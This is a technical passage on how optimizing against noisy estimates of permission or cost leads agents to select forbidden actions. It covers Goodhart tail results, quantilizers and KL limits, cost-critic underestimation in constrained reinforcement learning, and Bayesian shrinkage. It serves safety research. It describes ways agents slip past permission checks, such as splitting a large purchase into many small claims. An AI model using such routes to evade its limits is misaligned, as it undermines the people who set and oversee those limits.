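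The absence of large claims may be informative, though. If employees were free to make large purchases and one purchase in a hundred exceeded €5,000, the chance that none of 500 claims exceeded that amount would be only 0.7%. Something is probably keeping large purchases out of the claims, and a delegate that looks only at which claims succeeded will miss it.

### Why a search for value finds these cases

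The village clerk's misreading of "cost" affected all thirty vans equally, so a wider search did not make it worse. The delegate's error affects only expensive purchases, which are often the most useful ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, selecting for a high measure pushes the agent into the unfamiliar region. The delegate can get there by looking for value, without looking for high estimated slack, and the check fails to stop it.

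Suppose one in a thousand of the available purchases from approved suppliers costs more than €5,000, and each of these looks more valuable than any cheaper purchase. The delegate's check passes them all. A delegate that picks at random makes a forbidden purchase 0.1% of the time. If it instead picks whichever of 100 random purchases looks most valuable, it makes a forbidden purchase 9.5% of the time. With 5,000 to choose from, this rises to 99.3%.

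This also makes the failure hard to notice in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) warns that a measure may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and then fail sharply under strong optimization. If the company tested the delegate's rule on 100 randomly chosen purchases, there would be a 90% chance that none was forbidden.

The check can also reject unfamiliar actions that are permitted. Those errors remove some of the agent's options, but they do not offset the errors that let forbidden actions pass, because the agent can only choose actions that pass. The delegate's mistake about price never matters if its catalogue contains nothing over €200.

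### Light and heavy tails

The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations exceed five. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with the probability of exceeding x falling as 1/x³, 51% of those above 4 exceed 5.

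El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, again treat the measure M as the goal G plus an independent error X, but do not require X to be normally distributed. They ask what happens to G as selection for high M becomes stricter.

Suppose G is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a case has M = 10. If X has the same distribution, a goal of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a goal of 0 with an error of 10. If the error instead has the 1/x³ tail, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. A very high measure is partly due to a high goal when the error is normal, but almost entirely due to the error when it is heavy-tailed.

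| Goal | Error | What happens among the cases with the highest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the measure slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises and then falls back to its overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The correlation between goal and measure approaches 1 |
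| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation becomes negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. This is not a general rule, since in one of their examples with two power laws, the harm appeared only among about the top one in four million.

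Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions for success and failure when an agent accepts only cases with M of at least t, and t grows. The average goal rises without limit if

- G and X are independent,
- P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, which makes the error's tail lighter than any exponential, and
- G has a finite mean and no upper bound.

The error's tail need not be lighter than the goal's. A normal error with twice the spread of a normal goal satisfies these conditions.

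The average goal falls back to what it was before selection if

- G and X are independent,
- G has a finite mean,
- X is *subexponential*, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) approaches 2 for two independent errors, so that a very large sum is almost always due to one very large error, and
- for some p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(G > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero.

A heavier tail for the error is not enough to meet the last condition. If the error's tail falls as 1/t² and the goal's as 1/t^2.5, nearly every selected case ranks high because of error, but the rare exceptions have such high goal values that the average goal still grows, roughly as √t. If the goal's tail falls as 1/t^3.5 instead, the average goal returns to where it started. If the goal and the error swap roles in these conditions, selection raises only the goal.

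If the error is independent of the goal G, selection never makes the average of G worse than choosing at random would. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier online appendix by Thomas and Kwa, has a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring M to be at least t means requiring G to be at least t − x, which cannot lower the average of G.

There is no such guarantee when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. As a result, stricter selection makes the goal infinitely bad.

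Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two worked cases. In one, the goal is exponential and large errors tend to accompany low goals, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In the other, the goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the average goal among the selected cases grows as

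(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × t.

They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this relies on their condition that a exceeds b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so stricter selection lowers the goal even though all the variables are normally distributed.

Kwa and colleagues give another warning about light tails. They take a standard normal goal and a normal error with a variance of 4, but remove the error whenever the goal is outside the range from −1 to 1. This makes the measure more accurate but the result worse, because the goal's expected value no longer rises without limit as the selection threshold rises. They say it approaches zero, but it approaches one, because the cases most likely to reach a high threshold have goals near the top of that range.

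Dependence may matter more than tails in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments had shown that optimizing hard against such models eventually lowers the true quality of the answers, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation, though they could not rule out heavier tails in the models used in those experiments.

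### What carries over to permission

These theorems concern an agent that selects for M, which includes the error. They apply directly to a permission check if M is estimated slack, G is true slack, and the agent keeps raising the estimated slack it requires. Permission requires only that true slack be zero or more, so weaker conditions are enough. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and some candidates have a slack of at least 1, the forbidden share of the actions that pass approaches zero, even if slack has an upper limit. If the error is subexponential and very high slack is rare compared with very large errors, the forbidden share returns to what it was before the check. The extra factor tᵖ isn't needed, because a few actions with enormous slack can raise the average but can't make other actions permitted. Both results still require slack and error to be independent.

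When the agent selects for value, and value is unrelated to both slack and the check's error, the tails of the error affect only how many forbidden actions pass the check.

If the same error inflates both estimates, as with the overlooked gearbox, light tails still let the search find more valuable actions, but they don't stop it from selecting forbidden ones. Suppose true value, slack and the shared error are independent and normal. As the agent finds actions with higher estimated value, both their true value and the error rise. Eventually the error is so large that almost any action passes the check. In the earlier example, where 10% of candidates are forbidden, the probability that the selected action is forbidden rises from 0.58% toward 10%.

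If value is related to slack itself, the relevant tails are those of value among permitted and forbidden actions. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the matching problem of choosing the highest-scoring of n answers, some correct and some incorrect. With normal scores, the group with the larger spread wins in the end, even if its average is lower. If correct answers have the higher average but incorrect ones the larger spread, accuracy first improves with n and then deteriorates. Their estimate of the turning point is

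exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers and μ₂ and σ₂ those for incorrect ones.

Suppose permitted actions have a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and forbidden ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives a turning point of about seven actions, but it ignores how common each group is. If only 0.58% of passing actions are forbidden, the best forbidden action matches the best permitted one in value only after several million actions pass. In a trial with only a few dozen options, choosing by value would therefore appear to make the agent safer.

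### Staying close to approved actions

One proposal is to keep the agent near actions that people have already approved. Demski and Garrabrant describe Taylor's version, the *quantilizer*, which draws actions from a trusted distribution and picks at random from the top fraction f by estimated value. If the average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, the average overestimate among the chosen actions is at most c/f, because at worst all of the error is in the top fraction.

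The same reasoning gives a bound on forbidden actions even if no one knows which actions those are. Suppose 0.1% of the company's ordinary purchases are forbidden. The table compares this bound with the average value the delegate obtains, first if values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then if the probability of a value above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

| How the delegate chooses | Highest possible chance of a forbidden purchase | Average value, normal | Average value, power law |
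|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.75 | 6.3 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 2.67 | 20 |
| Best of 10,000 | About 100% | 3.85 | 177 |

With normally distributed values, the delegate that picks from the top 10% gets almost half the value of the best of 10,000 options, but with the power law it gets less than 4%. Caution therefore loses a lot of value when a few exceptional options hold most of it. The delegate also misses out on the machine, even if the board would gladly have approved it.

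Another version limits the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from trusted behavior, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the trusted source's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't limit the average of a heavy-tailed reward. If the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, an agent can raise its average reward by about 1.5 by increasing the chance of a reward above 1,000 to one in a thousand, with a divergence of about 0.013. Increasing the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million gives a similar gain with a divergence of only 0.00003. A KL limit works better for permission, because each action is either forbidden or not. If 0.1% of trusted actions are forbidden, a limit of 0.014 keeps the agent's rate to at most 1%.

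An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to give up every unfamiliar option. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that plans for the worst case among a set of models of the world and may defer to a mentor. Under an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented event. Over time, it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The delegate could similarly ask the manager about the machine.

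But the delegate will ask only if it recognizes the machine as unfamiliar. If it judges closeness by supplier, department and type of equipment, the machine may look just like the 500 claims. It can't learn from the claims that price matters, because price never mattered there. If it treats every difference as important, a claim submitted on an unusual weekday will also count as unfamiliar. To define closeness well, the delegate would need to know which differences affect permission, which is what it failed to learn. Even with a price limit on each purchase, the delegate could pay for the machine with 252 claims of just under €200.

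A learned model of trusted behavior has a similar weakness. Suppose trusted employees never take a certain action, but a model of them gives it a probability of 0.5% because the model cannot rule the action out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the employees. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, after an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an ideal Bayesian imitator, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, so the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly as data is added.

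## Underestimated costs in reinforcement learning with constraints

The company's delegate learned a rule from old claims and then searched for purchases. In reinforcement learning, a program learns and searches at the same time. It learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and its current estimates determine what it tries next. Researchers have trained such programs under a limit on cost and compared the programs' cost estimates with the true costs.

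### The cost critic

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost. A simulated robot might earn a reward for moving toward a goal and incur a cost of 1 each time it touches a hazard. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

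E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and d is the limit. The discount factor γ is slightly below one and gives later costs less weight. Slack is d minus the expected total cost, so it belongs to a whole policy and not to a single action.

The agent doesn't know its expected cost, so it learns a *cost critic*, usually a neural network, which estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Comparing this estimate with d is a permission check. After each step, the agent moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward

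c + γQ(s′, a′),

which is the cost it has just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates, and an error in one of them can spread to the others.

### Why the chosen actions look too cheap

In many methods, the agent adjusts its policy to increase estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The agent raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the estimated cost is below it. Whenever λ is positive, the agent favors actions with low estimated costs, including those whose costs it has underestimated.

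Underestimating costs is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed, because the lowest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this argument to policies that change in small steps. It adapts the argument from earlier work on rewards, which agents overestimate because they prefer high estimates.

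An agent can overestimate the reward and underestimate the cost of the same action. Suppose three actions have equal true rewards and equal true costs, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If λ, the weight on cost, is 1, the agent overestimates the reward of its chosen action by 0.60 on average and underestimates the cost by 0.60. If λ is 3, these figures become 0.27 and 0.80. A larger λ makes the agent try harder to avoid cost, but also makes it select more strongly for actions whose cost it has underestimated.

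The error can then grow because the critic learns from its own estimates. Suppose every action costs 0.25 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the true discounted total is 25. The agent always assumes that it will continue with whichever of three actions has the lowest estimated cost, and each update adds fresh errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the estimates. Choosing the minimum lowers the next estimate by only 0.085 on average, but this repeats at every later step. The total shortfall settles at 0.99 × 0.085/0.01, or about 8.4, so the critic estimates the cost at 16.6 instead of 25. This is an extreme case, because most agents change their policies gradually and do not jump to the lowest estimate.

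Experience tends to correct underestimated costs more than overestimated ones. An agent that underestimates an action's cost tends to try the action and learn from the cost it incurs, so it corrects these errors partly by breaking the cost limit. It tends to avoid actions whose costs it overestimates, and so may never discover the error.

An error in a cost estimate can also do harm where a similar error in a reward estimate would not. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates remain useful as long as they rank actions correctly, whereas the agent must compare its cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 28 and the estimate is 22, the agent lowers the cost penalty λ when it should raise it, and its next policy may have an even higher cost.

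### Estimated and true costs compared

Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two established methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the best policy within the cost limit while keeping each update small. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a feedback controller. During training, they compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in the environments tested. They plot the gaps but do not state their sizes.

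An average over 1,000 episodes estimates the true value with little random error. If the cost of a single episode had a standard deviation of 20, the average would have a standard error of about 0.6.

The comparison shows that the estimates were too low, but not how much of the shortfall came from selection. A new critic whose estimates start near zero will underestimate positive costs until it has learned more, even if the agent chooses actions at random. A critic can also lag behind a policy whose costs are rising. In Gao and colleagues' update rule for the standard critic, the next estimate is an average, not a minimum, so selection can affect the estimates only through changes in the policy. One could isolate the effect of selection by comparing the critic's error on actions the policy favors with its error on similar actions the policy does not favor, much as Thind and colleagues did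 for engineering designs.

Wu and colleagues had earlier found severe underestimation of costs in SAC-Lag, a method that also penalizes cost but learns from stored experience, much of it gathered under older policies. On both example tasks they show, the agent underestimated its true costs, which they estimated from 100 episodes at a time, and often exceeded the limit. They expect the problem to be worse for methods that learn from stored experience, because the data may not match what the current policy does. Some of the error may therefore be extremal rather than regressional.

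### Adding cost near known hazards

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE, makes the agent remember states in which it recently incurred a cost. When it reaches a new state, it finds the ten most similar states in this memory and adds an extra cost of

√(sum of ξ/(distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

An identical state contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at a distance of 1 contributes about 0.001, so the extra cost drops quickly with distance from known hazards. The agent rescales this extra cost and multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the critic's target. The agent raises the weight when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in recent episodes and lowers it when the estimate is above that cost.

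Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four simulated running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each method six times for ten million steps, with a cost limit of 25 in the main comparisons. With MICE, the estimation error approached zero and the agents broke the limit less often. On the running tasks, Gao and colleagues report no violations during training.

In the experiments, MICE lost little or no reward compared with methods that stayed within the limit. Some methods without the correction earned more but broke the limit, as PID Lagrangian did on one running task and CPO did on one navigation task. In those cases, only a policy that wasn't permitted could have earned the extra reward.

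The extra cost has to be added in the right places. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. They also tried using the higher of two critics' estimates, which mirrors a standard remedy for overestimated rewards. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the critics. If two critics have equally noisy, independent normal errors, taking the higher estimate adds 0.56 standard deviations on average, but only 0.18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

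MICE depends on feedback that may be hard to get in other settings. The agent must first visit costly states to fill its memory, and it needs observed costs to set the weight. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where such visits would be too costly, as in autonomous driving. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true values. The proof assumes a finite problem, a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and unlimited visits to each, so it does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

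### An upper confidence bound on cost

Wu and colleagues replace the single estimate with an *upper confidence bound*, a deliberately high estimate that the true cost should seldom exceed. They train several critics on the same data from different starting points and use

mean of the estimates + k × standard deviation of the estimates.

Suppose four critics estimate the cost of a policy at 20, 22, 24 and 26. The mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 2.24. If the upper bound is the mean plus k standard deviations, it is 24.1 with k = 0.5, which is within a limit of 25, and 27.5 with k = 2, which exceeds the limit. The safety margin therefore varies from case to case, because the mean estimate must be further below the limit when the critics' estimates differ more.

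When Wu and colleagues set k to zero, violations rose substantially, and on two tasks the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. A larger k generally reduced cost, but if k was too large the agent earned less reward, because the bound excluded policies that were in fact permitted. They used k = 0.5 on all but one of the benchmark tasks.

To recover some of the lost reward, they added a second component that makes the price on cost respond more strongly to the distance from the limit. The effective price is

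λ + w × (upper bound − d),

or zero if this is negative, where w is a positive constant. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the boundary. The agent then collects more data near one policy, its critics come to agree about that policy's cost, and the bound moves down toward the true value. The complete method earned about as much reward as the best methods that learn only from fresh experience, while using far fewer samples, although one of those methods earned more on several navigation tasks.

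Wu and colleagues also tested the complete method on an advertising platform, using 204.8 million bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The goal was to maximize advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, the method had both the lowest violation rate, at 17.3% compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and the highest payments, at more than twice those under any of the others. Since the methods differed in several ways, the trial doesn't show how much the upper bound contributed.

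The bound adjusts only for disagreement among the critics. If all four critics are too low by 6 for the same reason, their standard deviation does not change, and the bound is also too low by 6. Critics trained on the same data can easily share such an error, especially about actions missing from the data.

### Learning from a fixed record

This weakness matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try an action to find out its cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of upper bound in this setting. The agent updates its policy to increase reward when the bound is well below the limit, to reduce cost when the bound is well above it, and to do both in between. The method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior.

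The table compares their results on four simulated running tasks with those of an agent that imitates the recorded behavior. Rewards of 0 and 1 correspond to the worst and best recorded episodes, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Reward, imitation | Cost, imitation | Reward, Guo and colleagues | Cost, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 | 4.36 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 19.04 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
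| Hopper | 0.76 | 12.14 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.78 | 5.38 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The method stayed within the limit on every task and earned between 0.04 and 0.12 less reward than imitation, which always broke the limit. That difference is the effect of the whole method, and the upper bound alone could reduce reward by more or less.

Guo and colleagues also prove that staying close to the recorded behavior limits the increase in cost, but the bound is weak over long periods. If an action costs at most 1 and the KL divergence from the recorded policy is at most κ, the main term of the bound is √(2κ)/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.0001, this term allows an increase of 141, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

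In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) address unfamiliar actions without relying on critics to disagree. They train a model to generate state-action pairs, pick out those that look unsafe or unlike the data, and push the critic's average estimate for these pairs above a threshold. This could catch an action that every critic misjudges in the same way, but only if the model generates something similar and the method flags it as unusual. For example, the delegate that never learned that price matters might not generate the purchase of a €50,000 machine.

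### From numerical costs to permissions

In all these experiments, the environment supplies the cost as a number. The agent may fail to predict that it will touch a hazard, but it never has to work out whether touching a hazard is forbidden. The results therefore apply to the clerk's doubt about the gearbox, not to her doubt about whether "cost" includes insurance. Moral and legal permissions seldom come with such a signal. An agent that breaks a law may never be told, and it would then have no observed cost to correct its estimate.

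A limit on expected cost is also more lenient than most prohibitions. If half of a policy's episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 50, the policy satisfies a limit of 25. A rule against breaking into other people's computers does not allow an agent to offset a break-in in one episode by avoiding break-ins in others.

Comparing estimated costs with true costs separates two failures that a count of violations would combine. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy's true cost is 28. If the critic estimates 22, it has underestimated the cost. If the critic estimates 28, the estimate is right, and the agent exceeds the limit because the Lagrange multiplier λ is too low or has not yet had time to take effect.

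The agents in these studies control simulated robots or place advertising bids, so the results do not show whether language-model agents have the same bias when they judge their own authorization. Researchers could test this by recording how likely an agent thinks it is that each candidate action is authorized. The people who set the limits could then rule on the actions the agent selected and on a random sample of the others that passed its check. If selection causes the bias, the agent should be more overconfident about the selected actions. A report that an agent exceeded its authorized scope does not show whether the agent misjudged its permission or disregarded it, because the forbidden action can be the same in either case.

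## Whether Bayesian shrinkage removes the bias

An agent can learn from rulings on past actions that it has been overestimating slack, but only after it has acted. Smith and Winkler's remedy applies before the choice. The decision maker starts with a *prior*, the probabilities she holds before seeing any estimates. After seeing them, she updates the prior by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*, and ranks the options by their posterior means instead of their raw estimates.

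If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate V has an independent normal error with variance σ², the posterior mean is

(τ²V + σ²m)/(τ² + σ²).

This is a case of *shrinkage*, which moves an estimate toward what she expected beforehand. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. With m = 0 and both variances equal to one, shrinkage halves every estimate. If the error variance is 9 instead, it reduces each estimate to a tenth of its original value.

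### Why the surprise averages zero

Let D be everything the agent has observed when it chooses, and let v(i) be the posterior mean for option i given D. The choice depends only on D, so D determines which option is s. Therefore

E[μ(s) − v(s) | D] = E[μ(s) | D] − v(s) = 0,

and the average over all the data the agent might have seen is also zero. If the prior and the model of the errors are right, the expected postdecision surprise is zero.

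The same step works for permission. Let p(i) be the posterior probability that action i has a slack of zero or more. Given D, the selected action s is permitted with probability p(s), the same probability the agent had already assigned to it. If an agent keeps selecting actions that it rates 95% likely to be permitted, 95% of them are permitted, whether it found them among ten candidates or ten thousand. An optimizer that selects actions right at this 95% threshold therefore breaks the rule 5% of the time, compared with about half the time for the optimizer that selected actions with an estimated slack of zero.

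This is consistent with the earlier theorem that choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates leads to disappointment, because that theorem requires estimates that are unbiased for a given true value, and posterior means are not. For example, with a prior mean of 0 and equal prior and error variances, an option truly worth 2 gets a posterior mean that averages 1. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of proper conditioning, in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values when she chooses, so she needs figures that are right on average given the estimates.

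Another reader of that post objected that the adjusted figures are also estimates, so they have the same problem. The objection holds if and only if the prior is wrong. Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20, and both its posterior mean and the true value of that option average 0.60. If all three options are instead worth exactly 0 but the decision maker uses the same prior, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Shrinkage reduces it to 0.42, which is still 0.42 too high on average.

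### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid stated the principle behind the proof, that posterior distributions are "already fully conditioned on the data" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). The posterior for a quantity is therefore the same whether someone chose the quantity in advance or picked it after seeing the data. If van 17 comes top of the clerk's list, she should believe the same about it as if she had always planned to ask about van 17 and had then seen the same thirty estimates.

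This is awkward because statisticians who do not use priors agree that one must correct for selection. When the prior is very spread out, the formula above hardly changes an estimate, so a Bayesian reaches the same uncorrected figure that those statisticians reject. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, admits that one can deny this is a paradox, but adds that people with enough faith in logic will deny that any paradox exists.

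Dawid attributed the problem to the prior. A prior that spreads true values evenly over a vast range implies that nearly all of them are large compared with the errors. If they were, high estimates would seldom be due to error and would need no correction. Rasines and Young conclude that a prior that looks uninformative without selection can amount to a strong assumption when estimates are selected.

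Yekutieli (2018), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how much the prior matters. He simulated 100,000 genes, most with a true effect close to zero, and measured each with a standard normal error. A standard test selected the 932 genes with the most extreme measurements. For each gene, he then computed an interval that should contain the true effect with 95% probability. With the prior that had generated the effects, the intervals contained the true effect for 888 of the 932 selected genes, or 95.3%. With a flat prior, they contained it for 95.1% of all 100,000 genes but only 610 of the selected ones, or 65.4%. For one selected gene with a measured effect of 3.40, the flat prior left the estimate unchanged, and the right prior reduced it to 1.68.

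An agent that checked its probabilities on typical actions could therefore find nothing wrong with a flat prior, because the error appears only among the actions it selects.

### What the losing options reveal

Senn (2008) examined the paradox using a drug example, which Yekutieli also works through. Each drug's true effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its measured effect has an error variance of 4. The posterior mean for the drug with the largest measured effect is a fifth of that measurement, regardless of how many other drugs there are.

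Senn then supposed that the drugs belong to one class, whose average effect is itself uncertain. The other drugs' measurements are then evidence about the class average, and so about the winner's true effect. Suppose there are ten drugs, half of the variance in their true effects comes from the class, and the winner's measured effect is 3.25. The winner's posterior mean is 0.93 if the other nine measurements average 1, and 0.30 if they average −0.5. It still needs no separate correction for the winner's rank, because the ten measurements already determine that rank.

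But people sometimes remember only the winner's measurement. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculate the appropriate estimate for this case. In the same example, someone who knows only that a drug measured 3.25 would estimate its effect at 0.65, but would lower that to 0.40 on learning that the drug ranked first of ten. When the measurement errors are more strongly correlated across drugs than the true effects are, ignoring the rank leads to an underestimate instead.

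The clerk should therefore keep all thirty estimates, or at least remember that she chose from thirty vans. If the other vans turned out to be expensive to run, the van she likes probably costs more to run than the mechanic thinks.

### When selection needs a model of its own

Yekutieli argues that Dawid's principle covers only one way selection can happen. In an example of this kind, students' true abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each exam score is ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and a college admits students who score above 0. If an admitted student scored 1, the best estimate of their ability is 0.5, the same as without selection.

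Now suppose a schoolteacher must assess every student but may use only scores above 0. It is as if each student retook the exam until they scored above 0, and the teacher saw only that score. If a student's score is 1, the teacher should estimate their ability at about 0.1. Weak students no longer drop out, so a passing score is less evidence of ability than it was for the professor.

In Yekutieli's terms, ability is a "random" parameter for the professor, because each new score comes with a new student, and a "fixed" one for the teacher, because selection acts on repeated scores for the same student. With a fixed parameter, one must divide the usual posterior at each true value by the probability of passing given that value, then rescale it to sum to one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from product testing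 at Meta. A company that tests many different changes and launches the best ones needs only a good prior, but a company that tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favorable results needs a further correction.

The same two cases arise when estimating whether an action is permitted. Suppose slack has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the check's error has a standard deviation of 1, and an action passes with an estimated slack of 1. If it passed on the first attempt, the probability that it is forbidden is 24%. If the agent reran the check on that action until it passed, with fresh errors each time, and did not record the number of attempts, the probability is 45%. If the agent recorded that the check failed exactly once before passing, the probability is 46%.

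Dawid's principle still holds in this example if the agent describes its data correctly. "The check returned 1" and "I ran the check until it passed, and it then returned 1" are different observations, and Bayes' rule gives a different answer for each. The agent goes wrong when it discards the failures and then reasons as if they had never happened.

Yekutieli also applies the fixed calculation to Senn's drugs. With two independent drugs that measure 0 and 2, it lowers the winner's posterior mean from 0.4 to 0.164. The calculation assumes that the true effects stay constant while someone repeats the experiment until the same drug wins. The ordinary posterior is the right one for the clerk because she examines thirty vans once, keeps all the estimates, and would have been equally willing to buy any of them.

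Rasines and Young would still make the correction by default, since it is often unclear which description fits. They also point out that the ordinary posterior can perform badly for particular true values even if it is right on average. In a simulation with a standard normal prior and a fairly accurate measurement, they kept only positive measurements and found that the resulting intervals were very poorly calibrated when the true value was low, as it is for forbidden actions. But when the parameter is random, the correction makes estimates too low. The professor would estimate an ability of 0.1 for students who average 0.5, and an agent would similarly reject many permitted actions.

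### Shrinking an estimate of slack

Shrinkage usually lowers the estimated value of the selected action, because that estimate is above average. But an agent that gains by approaching the boundary often selects an action with less estimated slack than average, and shrinkage then raises the slack estimate.

Suppose the check estimates an action's slack at 0, with an error standard deviation of 1. If slack in the population has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is 0.5 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, so the probability that the action is forbidden is 24%. If the population mean is −1 instead, the posterior mean is −0.5 and the probability is 76%. With a flat prior, the probability is 50%. These probabilities differ only because the agent's beliefs about the population differ.

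Shrinkage toward a mostly permitted population makes borderline actions look safer. This is correct if the action is typical of that population. For example, if most vans on the market cost well under the £12,000 budget, a van that seems to cost exactly £12,000 is more likely to cost slightly less than slightly more.

A noisier check strengthens the effect. If the error standard deviation is 3 instead of 1 and the population mean is 1, an action with an estimated slack of 0 has only a 17% chance of being forbidden. The agent knows less about this action, so it relies more on the population, in which 16% of actions are forbidden. If the agent applies the same prior to new kinds of action that it understands poorly, it will rate them almost as safe as the average familiar action.

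A more accurate check reduces the prior's influence, but only slowly for borderline actions. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the estimated slack is 0, the probability that the action is forbidden is still 40% under one prior and 60% under the other. If the estimated slack is 1 instead, the probability is below 0.1% under both priors.

### Value as evidence about permission

The proof of no surprise requires the posterior to condition on all the data that affect the choice. An agent that chooses by value must therefore condition its posterior for permission on value too.

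In the earlier example where forbidden actions are worth 2 more on average, an agent that considers only the check's verdict calculates that a passing action is 99.4% likely to be permitted, whatever its value. That posterior is correct given the verdict alone. If the agent also considers value, the probability for a passing action worth 4 falls to 30%.

An action's attractiveness is thus evidence about whether it is permitted. Here, a more attractive action is less likely to be permitted, because the best opportunities are mostly forbidden. The reverse is true where forbidden actions are worth less, as with vans that have worn brakes.

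If the agent knows the population and the candidates are independent, it needs no further correction for the length of the search. An action worth 4 that passes is 70% likely to be forbidden whether it was the best of ten or ten thousand. Longer searches are riskier because they find more actions worth 4, and the full posterior already accounts for that.

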